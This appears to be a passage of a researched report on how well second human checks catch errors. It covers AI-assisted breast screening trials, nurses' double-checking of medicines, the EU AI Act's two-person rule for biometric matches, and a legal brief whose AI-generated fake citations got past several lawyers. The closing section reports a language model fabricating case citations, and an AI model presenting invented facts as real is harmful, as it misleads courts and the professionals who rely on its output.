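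The two groups also had different reasons to trust the software. Dratsch's radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas Sossavi's second readers read a page describing the algorithm's accuracy and common mistakes, then practised on ten sample cases. Sossavi's readers then saw many false alarms (304 of the 420 areas the algorithm marked were not cancer), which probably made them look more closely. If so, readers might look less closely with a better algorithm, whose errors would be rarer and harder to anticipate.

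Whether radiologists reject an algorithm's wrong reading also depends on the kind of error. Dratsch's team invented plausible wrong ratings, while the algorithm in Sossavi's study made real errors, some of which were easy for a radiologist to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses.

This offers another explanation for the doubled odds. In half of the cases, the second readers did not know whether the boxes came from a machine, so distrust of machines can't easily explain their corrections in those cases. They may have corrected the algorithm more often because its mistakes were more obvious than a colleague's. Controlling for whether the first reading was correct does not account for how plausible it looked. Comparing the effect in disclosed and concealed cases would help separate the two explanations.

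Neither experiment resembles ordinary screening very closely. At a realistic cancer rate, Sossavi's second readers would have recalled 17–21% of women, compared with about 4% in England. These readers had no earlier mammograms to consult, and the high proportion of cancers in the set may have made them more alert.

### When both readers see the same output

A programme that gives radiologists an algorithm may well give it to both readers. *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening* notes that the European Commission's breast cancer initiative recommends double reading supported by AI. Both readers are then exposed to the same algorithm's errors, even when the second reading is blinded.

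The Nottingham results give a rough idea of the cost. On the cancers that the algorithm missed, a typical reader missed 29% unaided and 61% with the algorithm. Suppose that two such readers judge each of these cancers independently, and that either can flag it:

| Who sees the algorithm's output | Cancers that both readers miss |
|---|---|
| Neither reader | 8% |
| One reader | 18% |
| Both readers | 37% |

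Two readers who both see the output would miss more of these cancers than one reader without it. Some cancers are harder to find than others, so the true figures are probably higher in every row. The calculation leaves out the cancers the algorithm marks correctly, which both readers may be more likely to detect.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists in Sweden double-read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and discussed any case that either reader had flagged. At least six weeks later they repeated the process with the same algorithm's scores and marks available during both readings and the discussion. Both sessions used blinded second readings.

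| | Without the algorithm | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by at least one reader, out of 379 | 318 | 295 |
| Cancers recalled after discussion, out of 379 | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women recalled, out of 379 | 124 | 53 |

With the algorithm, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had caught earlier and caught 16 they had missed. Eleven flagged cancers were dismissed at the discussion in each session, so the whole net loss of 23 came from women whom neither reader had flagged and whose cases never reached the discussion. Both readers changed earlier positive readings to negative, one in 66 of 321 cases and the other in 102 of 251, and about a third of these changes concerned women who had cancer.

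Careless checking does not explain all of this. In the first session the readers flagged far more healthy women than they would in practice, probably because they noticed how many cancers the set contained. The algorithm's threshold came from ordinary screening, and seeing its readings moved them back towards their normal behaviour. Recalling 71 fewer healthy women could be worth some missed cancers in a real programme, where healthy women far outnumber those with cancer. But the second reader gave little protection against this shift, because the algorithm had moved both readers' thresholds together.

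The largest real-world dataset is more favourable to the algorithm. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 460,000 women in Germany, where radiologists could choose for each case whether to use a viewer with AI. The vendor, Vara, employed some of the authors. At least one reader used the viewer for 260,739 women, including 107,769 for whom both did. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The main comparison combines cases where one reader used the viewer with cases where both did, so it can't show whether the second reader added less when both used the algorithm.

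The viewer labelled more than half of cases "normal" in the reader's worklist before the reader opened them, but it warned about a suspicious case only after the reader had judged it unsuspicious. Readers accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected more than half, which suggests that they did not simply defer to the viewer, although some of the rejected warnings may have been right.

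The "normal" label is the more likely source of shared omission errors. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 cases with that label, while the control group found 25 among the 107,164 cases that the algorithm would have labelled normal. At the control group's rate, the AI group should have found about 36. The shortfall of 16 could be the result of both readers relaxing, but the difference is barely larger than chance would explain, and the comparison is not randomised. The AI group also recalled a slightly higher share of these women, which would be unexpected if readers had stopped looking. Even if the algorithm caused the whole shortfall, 16 is far fewer than the 204 cancers found after its warnings.

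More recent studies have measured agreement between people who use the same algorithm. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that junior radiologists' agreement rose from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.50, while senior radiologists' rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.76. Accuracy improved in both studies, so much of the new agreement must have been on correct answers. But kappa would also rise if people adopted the same wrong answers. A second reader's value depends on how often two people agree when the algorithm is wrong.

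He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, measured shared errors directly. They taught 576 medical novices at a Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans, and randomly varied when the novices had help from an algorithm. Those who had its help during training became more accurate, but they made more errors in common than those who had it only while doing the task. Two reviewers who learned from the same software may therefore share some of its errors even if neither is using it. In a second experiment, however, novices who had used the algorithm in earlier cases made fewer errors in common when they later worked without it.

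One way to avoid a shared cause of error is to keep the algorithm's output from both readers until they have finished. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without the algorithm, which could then send a case to the consensus meeting even if both had judged it normal. This addresses the weakness in the Swedish experiment, where cancers that both readers had missed were never discussed.

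*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing datasets, four of them medical, to compare giving people AI advice with having a person and an AI judge separately and a second person settle disagreements. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. People who received advice often ignored it when it was right, adopting only 34% of correct suggestions that contradicted their first judgement.

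When the AI was wrong, though, the independent arrangement did about 12 percentage points worse than advice. People who had correctly disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 80% of the time after seeing its advice, while a second person deciding independently rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. That person had no AI advice to defer to, so the most likely explanation is that the cases the AI got wrong were often hard for people too.

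## Screening programmes that replace the second radiologist with an algorithm

Radiologists who see an algorithm's result before giving their own opinion often follow it when it is wrong. A screening programme can limit this by having the algorithm assess each mammogram separately, in place of the second radiologist. This also roughly halves radiologists' reading workload, which appeals to programmes that are short of radiologists.

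Researchers have tested three main designs. In the first, the algorithm and the remaining radiologist read mammograms separately, and a panel settles their disagreements. In the second, the algorithm scores every mammogram first, and the scores determine which ones get two human readers. In the third, the algorithm shows nothing until the radiologists have judged a mammogram normal, then prompts another look if it rates the image as suspicious. The second design usually shows the score before the radiologist has looked at the image, while the other two let the radiologist judge first.

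### Sorting mammograms before anyone reads them

Sweden's MASAI trial tested the sorting design by randomly assigning 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or reading with an algorithm called Transpara. The algorithm gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). These made up 7.2% of the algorithm group, so most examinations had one human reader. The algorithm group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the double-reading group.

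The radiologists saw the score from the start, but were told to switch on the algorithm's marks only after finishing their own reading. Hernström and colleagues showed the score early because they wanted a "beneficial bias", in which a low score would make radiologists slower to raise a false alarm and a high score would make them slower to dismiss a suspicious area.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The first row of the table below comes from the earlier paper.

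| | With the algorithm | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, because they include the cancers that screening missed. The trial was designed to show that the algorithm would not raise this rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) attributes a 12% reduction to the algorithm, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = .41).

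The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant but easy to misread. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the algorithm and 93 without it. Screening with the algorithm found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer emerged in the next two years. Most of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening or never been found at all. Finding them early may still help, and the algorithm group had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 cm (38 against 48).

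MASAI shows that one radiologist with this algorithm can do about as well as two without it, at least in Sweden with experienced readers. The trial does not measure automation bias, because radiologists in the algorithm group saw its scores and marks, and nobody recorded what they would have decided without them. If low scores led them to overlook some cancers, the results combine those losses with gains elsewhere. The radiologists did not follow the algorithm blindly. They were instructed to recall women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them.

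The trial also can't show what a second radiologist would have added for women whose mammograms were read by only one, because no group had both the algorithm and two readers for everyone. A programme could go further and leave low-risk mammograms unread. Eisemann and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this in PRAIM, the German study in which radiologists could choose a viewer with AI. If nobody had read the 57% of mammograms that the algorithm labelled normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the algorithm, and recalls 15% lower. But the programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in mammograms labelled normal, and no human would have checked the algorithm's result for most women.

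### The algorithm as a separate reader

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, kept the algorithm's judgement apart from the radiologists'. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an algorithm read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's decisions. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case with all the algorithm's information in front of them. Lunit, which makes the algorithm, paid part of the costs. Since every woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women:

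| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the algorithm | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The algorithm alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the algorithm | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing a radiologist with the algorithm raised the number of flags by 21%, but the panel dismissed so many of them in discussion that recalls fell by 4%. The last column counts only cancers in women the panel recalled, so it leaves out any correct flag the panel dismissed.

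In a later analysis, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, looked at how the panel's decision depended on who had raised the flag:

| Flagged by | Women | Share recalled | Share of those recalled who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Algorithm and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |
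| Both radiologists, not the algorithm | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34% |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the algorithm. Yet recalls found 19 cancers among women flagged only by the algorithm and nine among those flagged by only one radiologist. Panels recalled more than half of the women flagged by both radiologists, but of the 360 recalled whom the algorithm had not flagged, only nine had cancer.

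The 22% shows only that the panels demanded stronger evidence before acting on the algorithm's flags. The 1,800 women they did not recall could have included many with cancers that only the algorithm had flagged, or hardly any. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to check this once they could count interval cancers. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that panels leaned towards dismissal because they knew that two radiologists had already found nothing suspicious. In a programme that had really replaced one radiologist, only one would have found nothing, so the panels might dismiss fewer of the algorithm's flags.

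### Cancers that the panel dismissed

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) has the follow-up that ScreenTrustCAD lacked. It used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Google built the algorithm, employs some of the authors and trained the participating readers, as it would when selling the product. The study was publicly funded.

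The researchers combined the first reader's original decision with either the original second reader's decision or the algorithm's. Pairs drawn from 22 screening readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every recall.

| Share flagged or recalled | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and algorithm, before arbitration | Human and algorithm, after |
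|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers originally found at screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the human and algorithm together had flagged 473 women with cancer, 70 more than the two humans had. After arbitration, the difference was only nine (356 against 347). Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with an algorithm was no worse than keeping a human one, within a margin of five percentage points, but did not lead to earlier detection.

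The panels overruled 93 of the algorithm's correct recalls. The original readers had found only 13 of these cancers, and the other 80 were interval cancers or cancers found at the next screening. The algorithm had flagged about 105 women whose cancers were found later in these ways, and the panels overruled it for roughly 76% of them. They overruled 74% of its false alarms (2,307 of 3,124). For cancers that the original programme had missed, the panels therefore separated the algorithm's correct flags from its false ones no better than if they had dismissed three quarters of all flags at random.

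The radiologists had better reasons for not recalling these women than the total of 93 cases suggests. The researchers could compare the algorithm's marks with the cancer's position in 84 of those cases. In 36, the algorithm had marked the wrong place, so recalling the woman because of the mark would have been right only by luck. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. The remaining four women each had more than one cancer, and the algorithm had correctly marked only one in each woman.

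About three quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram available, compared with about half of all the women in the algorithm's arbitrated cases. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is less worrying, but the algorithm could not take this into account because it does not analyse earlier images. It also displayed boxes without a score for how suspicious each one was. The panels saw those boxes at the same time as the first reader's opinion, so they often saw a correct flag alongside a colleague's all-clear.

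Upholding every flag would not have been sensible. For each of the 93 cancers, the panels correctly overruled about 25 of the algorithm's false alarms, and accepting all of these flags would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%. Healthy women made up 93% of all arbitrated cases, so a panel had good reason to expect the next woman to be healthy too.

Using the algorithm raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The number more than doubled at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. That estimate excludes the 8.7% of women whose images the algorithm could not process, who would still need two human readers.

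The study may exaggerate how many cases real panels would dismiss. Among the cases with two human readers, the panels decided not to recall 26 women whom the original programme had recalled and found to have cancer. Perhaps the panels were more willing to dismiss cases because nobody's care depended on their decision, or perhaps any new panel would disagree with the original one about some borderline cases.

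The comparison may also favour the algorithm before arbitration, because the two human readers were probably not independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same algorithm, lists two screening services with almost the same numbers of women and cancers, and neither service blinded its readers. The lack of blinding probably matters little for missed cancers, because in the much larger English comparison by Cooper and colleagues, second readers recalled 2.3% of the women whom the first reader had passed, whether or not they could see that decision.

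### Why another human often misses the same cancer

Panels would lose some of the algorithm's correct flags even if they trusted it as much as a colleague. In the earlier example, half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and any human reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. The errors that the first reviewer misses are therefore mostly hard (55 out of every 60, or 92%). If the algorithm catches one of these and a second human arbitrates, that person will fail to see it 51% of the time, compared with 30% for errors in general. About half of the algorithm's additional catches are then lost, even if it judged independently of both humans, because its flags need approval from someone who tends to miss the same errors as the first reviewer.

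The same thing happened in an eye-screening study where distrust of the algorithm could not have affected the specialists' labels. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used 6,904 photographs of the retina from a hospital in Seoul. Three specialists had labelled every photograph without seeing the algorithm's output or each other's labels. The researchers then simulated double reading by the algorithm and one specialist, and used another specialist's existing label to settle disagreements. This amounts to a majority vote among the algorithm and two specialists. Two of the four authors work for VUNO, which makes the algorithm.

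Such a vote corrects the algorithm's mistakes only when both humans are right, because a case goes to the arbitrator only if the first specialist disagrees with the algorithm. For macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, the specialists rarely raised false alarms, so the vote removed between 64% and 94% of the algorithm's 358 false alarms, depending on which two specialists took part. However, it corrected only 2 to 20 of the algorithm's 67 misses. The vote did better with diabetic eye disease, on which the specialists agreed more often, but it still corrected only about half of the algorithm's 37 misses.

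The choice of specialists also determined how many of the algorithm's correct flags were kept. The three specialists diagnosed macular degeneration in 17.4%, 12.5% and 7.8% of photographs, while the true figure was 14.2%. The algorithm alone found 92.9% of cases. It found 95.0% when combined with the two specialists who diagnosed the disease most often, but only 84.2% with the two who diagnosed it least often, about the same as three humans voting. Given these percentages, the two stricter specialists must have outvoted the algorithm on at least 85 of the 882 cases it had correctly identified.

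The specialists' own labels helped determine which photographs counted as diseased, so the study may understate how many errors they shared. It still suggests that programmes should choose arbitrators partly for how often they detect what the first reader misses. A very strict arbitrator is good at removing false alarms but can cancel the benefit of an algorithm that detects more disease.

### Alerts after the radiologist has decided

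In MASAI, where radiologists saw the algorithm's output while reading, screening found 29% more cancers than two radiologists did. In ScreenTrustCAD, where a panel considered the algorithm's flags afterwards, the gain was 4%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that having the output during reading may partly explain the difference. This is far from certain, because the two studies also used different algorithms and thresholds. But a radiologist who looks again at a marked area and changes their mind can then support the flag in person, which no radiologist can do when the flag comes from the algorithm alone.

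The safety net in PRAIM gave radiologists that chance while still letting them judge first. When a reader accepted one of its alerts, the case went to the usual consensus conference. Half of the 1,077 accepted alerts led to a recall, and 38% of the women recalled had cancer. In Stockholm, panels recalled under 5% of the women whom only the algorithm had flagged. A radiologist had already taken a second look at the PRAIM cases, which removed many weak flags and may also have made the rest more persuasive.

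Eisemann and colleagues count the resulting 204 cancers as ones that screening would otherwise have missed. That count is probably too high, since the other radiologist may have flagged some of them unaided.

A study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen, Scotland, ran its algorithmic check later, after both readers and any arbitration had finished (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*). The algorithm's maker employed some of the authors. The algorithm flagged 1,345 women whom the normal process had not recalled. Reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Arbitration had already considered four of those 11 women and not recalled them, so a specific prompt can sometimes lead reviewers to correct a panel's mistake.

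Reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of these extra reviews and recalled under 1% of those women, compared with 31% of the few women whose cases took more than two minutes. Obvious false alarms take less time to review, so the figures do not show that the reviewers were careless. The most common reason for dismissing a flag, given in 54% of dismissals, was that the area had not changed notably since an earlier mammogram. Without longer follow-up, the researchers could not say how many cancers remained among the 1,290 women who were not recalled.

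de Vries and colleagues also simulated a programme that combines this safety net with a partial replacement of the second reader. The algorithm would stand in for the second human only when it and the first reader both saw no reason for a recall, and every other case would still get two human readers. The programme would find 10.4% more cancers with about the same number of recalls. It would save 31% of human readings if one person reviewed each of the algorithm's extra flags, but only 19% if three did. The simulation assumes that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew that, for most women, no colleague would look at the mammogram after them.

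## Rules that require a second check in hospitals and in EU law

Screening software can hide the first radiologist's decision from the second, but nurses who give medicines can rarely keep their checks separate in this way. When a hospital requires two people to check a dose, the first nurse usually calls over a colleague who is busy with something else, and both look at the same syringe. Hospitals have required these checks for decades, so their experience shows how a compulsory second check works when people do it many times a day. A new EU rule will require two people to check certain matches made by facial recognition and similar systems, and those checks could easily lack independence too.

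### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose alone and only then compares the answer with what the first nurse prepared. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what answer to expect. *Independent Double Checks* (2019), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) in the United States, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague can see 5 units in the syringe and correctly say yes without learning that the prescription was for 2 units.

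Independent checking catches some errors better than others. If one nurse miscalculates a dose, a second nurse who calculates it alone will rarely make the same mistake. But a badly designed label can mislead both nurses, and Pfeiffer (2020) notes that noise can also affect both at once.

ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential to a double check, while three quarters preferred to do the check together. Their employers may not have told them that independence matters. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined the policies of 94 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Every trust required a double check for controlled drugs, but most policies neither stressed nor explained independence.

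### What nurses do when the policy is clear

Clearer instructions may not be enough. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes her team's 2021 study, in which observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts to find errors. The hospital's policy explained independent checking at length and included a flow chart.

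| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a complete double check | 3,332 | 416 |
| Independent double checks | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |

Nurses called a colleague for 94% of the doses that required a second check, but they checked independently only 1% of the time. The signatures alone would have suggested high compliance.

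For doses that required a double check, the check made no detectable difference to errors. But only 231 of these doses went without a complete double check, too few to rule out a benefit. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher with a double check. The error count also included departures from manufacturers' instructions and hospital policy, some of which nobody could catch by looking at a syringe.

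Where the check was optional, the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses asked for one. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so independence cannot explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. Perhaps a nurse who is unsure about a dose tells the colleague why, and the colleague checks that more carefully. Or nurses may have asked for a check when they had more time to be careful anyway. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss primed checks altogether.

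Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, the unit saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. However, it counted only errors reported by staff, usually a small fraction of the total.

### Trials of double checking

Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies from hospitals and one simulated ward. They rated only three as good. One measured only how often nurses followed the procedure. Another, which observed 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were less than half as high when nurses double-checked. The third, a simulation trial, showed no significant overall benefit, according to the review. No study in the review measured harm to patients, and only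 three reported whether checks were independent or primed.

The weaker studies included two trials on real wards. In the larger one, which covered 129,234 doses on Australian geriatric wards, double checking reduced recorded errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. But some kinds of error were recorded only if staff chose to report them, and recorded errors fell on all the wards as the trial went on. The other trial, of insulin injections, used nurses' own reports of errors in the double-checking group but medical records in the other group, a difference that favoured double checking. Koyama and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient, which leaves open whether a well-conducted check would work.

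They also describe observations of 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital. Nurses followed most steps of the double-checking procedure at least 90% of the time, but they double-checked the dose calculation, where a second person working independently should help most, only 30% of the time.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated patient a drug that required either a single or a double check. They planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial in each scenario. With a double check, 33% of pairs caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong vial, compared with 9% and 54% with a single check.

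Two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. Koyama and colleagues point out that the comparison is also flawed because it used two different drugs. Nurses had to double-check insulin but not midazolam, a sedative, and they may take more care over insulin whatever the policy. Independent checks caught the wrong dose more often than primed ones, but the experimenters did not randomly assign nurses to either kind, so the more careful pairs may have chosen to check independently.

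Checks can work even less well in an emergency. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019) reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step together and missed the error. A more independent check might have helped in those cases, but the other 15 errors needed a check that covered the step where the error occurred.

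How well a second check works can depend heavily on what the checker looks at. ISMP cites a simulation in which nurses doing the second check used a checklist to find drugs intended for the wrong patient. They caught 15% of these errors when the checklist did not mention the patient's identifiers and 80% when it did.

### A trial of truly independent checks

Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) tested how well independent checks work when nurses really do them, which none of the evidence above shows. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through two-hour simulations with planted errors. Each pair did some rounds with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order.

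The middle column below is the share of errors that two nurses would catch if each did as well as a nurse checking alone and their misses were unrelated:

| Nurses | Single check | Expected from two independent nurses | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

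Overall, the second nurse added about half of the expected gain, much as in the Berlin experiment on pairs monitoring a chemical plant. Statistical adjustment reduced the improvement from 17%, as calculated from these percentages, to 11%.

Loafing accounts for part of the shortfall. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to catch an error as the first of two checkers than when checking alone. If that means a fall from 66% to 60%, and the second checkers' rate fell equally, two nurses with unrelated misses would still have caught 84% of errors, but the pairs caught 78%. The gap suggests that the nurses also tended to miss the same errors, with a correlation of about 0.25.

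More surprisingly, early-career nurses caught more errors alone than senior nurses did, but a second check did not improve their results. They caught 26% more errors alone than as first checkers, which implies that they found only about 58% of errors as first checkers. The second nurse then caught roughly a fifth of the errors they missed. Deference probably doesn't explain why they did worse as first checkers, since they had no earlier answer to defer to. They may have relied on a colleague to catch their mistakes. The difference between junior and senior nurses is larger than chance would easily explain, but it comes from a secondary analysis of a fairly small trial, so it is not yet a good reason to reserve double checks for senior staff.

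Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The trial only partly supports this, because independent checks caught more errors on average, and the experienced nurses came close to what two independent people would achieve. The stronger argument is that independent checks are impractical. They took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers that they could not do this on a busy ward. Most hospitals must therefore choose between the primed checks they already have and fewer but better checks.

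ISMP is more optimistic about double checking. Citing studies in which checkers caught up to 95% of errors, it calculates that a second check could cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. The benefit was far smaller in the 2026 trial, where the nurses' second check reduced missed errors by about a third. However, ISMP recommends independent checks only for selected high-risk tasks, such as programming an infusion pump, and considers barcode scanning more reliable for confirming the drug, dose and patient.

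A five-year research programme that began in England in January 2025 may provide better evidence on safe single checking. It includes a trial of an intervention to support safe single checking (Halligan, 2025).

### The EU rule on biometric matches

Article 14(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies to high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, which identify people, usually from a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as passport gates.

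The requirement for a second check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are not exempt automatically, but a government can exempt them by law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the second check where mistakes do the most harm.

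The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start of this requirement from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new fixed date replaced the Commission's plan to link the start to the readiness of supporting measures. Most systems already in use by December 2027 will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes.

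### What "separately" demands

The rule clearly requires more than one person's approval, but it does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's decision. On a narrow reading, two people must each examine the match and record a confirmation, but the second may see that the first has already confirmed it. A stricter reading would require the second person to decide before seeing the first decision. The stricter reading better fits the rule's purpose of stopping people from acting on false matches, because a second person who copies the first decision does not catch any errors. But the text does not use the word "independently" or forbid sharing the first result, so the narrow reading is hard to rule out.

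The Act's introductory recitals give the narrow reading some support. They allow one of the two people to be the system's operator, and suggest that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. A log with two names and times would show that two people had approved the match, but not how they reached their decisions. Similarly, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a review of hospital studies, notes that a record of two nurses completing a medicine check does not mean that they checked independently.

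The Sydney hospital defined what an independent check was, yet only 1% of its compulsory checks were independent. A rule that doesn't define independence will probably do no better unless the equipment enforces it. Enforcement should be much easier for face matches than for syringes, because software can send the same pair of images to two people in different rooms and withhold each answer until both have decided, as some English screening centres already do.

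A high score from the system can also influence both people, even if neither sees the other's decision. Article 14(5) does not explicitly require anyone to hide the score. Hiding it would help, but reviewers who receive only proposed matches would still know that the system had matched the two faces. An organisation could weaken that cue by mixing in pairs of images known to show different people.

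Requiring two confirmations lets either person block a false match. But the rule does not prevent an organisation from consulting a third person when one of the first two objects. If the third person confirmed the match, "at least two" people would still have done so. Much of the second reviewer's benefit could then be lost, as with arbitration in breast screening.

Even reviewers who never influence each other may confirm the same false matches, because these are likely to be lookalikes. A system that searches a large database returns the people who look most like the person in the image. A blurred camera image would also make both reviewers prone to the same mistake. In such cases, giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as records of where the suspect was at the time, may help more than having them compare the same two faces again.

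## Language-model errors that passed several professional reviewers

Courts and governments rely on documents that several professionals have worked on. When part of the text comes from a language model, those professionals also have to catch hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, such as a citation of a court case that never existed. In a few cases where they failed to, public sworn or official accounts describe in unusual detail what each person received, believed and checked.

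### A legal brief from two firms

In Lacey v. State Farm, a California insurance dispute, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the plaintiff. In April 2025 they filed a ten-page brief arguing that a special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to settle such questions, should examine documents the insurer wanted to withhold. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) includes sworn statements from three of the lawyers that let readers trace the false citations from one lawyer to the next.

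An Ellis George partner who was busy preparing for a trial used Google Gemini and two legal AI tools to research an outline. He emailed it to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and they did not ask where the citations came from. The associate then drafted the brief.

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Citations checked before filing | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis George partner | Wrote the outline, approved the final draft | None | The drafters would check them |
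| K&L Gates associate | Wrote the draft | Only those he had found himself | The outline's citations had already been checked |
| K&L Gates partner | Commented on the draft | None | Someone would check them before filing |

A fourth lawyer, an associate at Ellis George, helped with the revisions. The special master concluded that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the outline's research. Each lawyer's miss rate for those citations was therefore close to 100%, so it makes no difference whether their misses were correlated.

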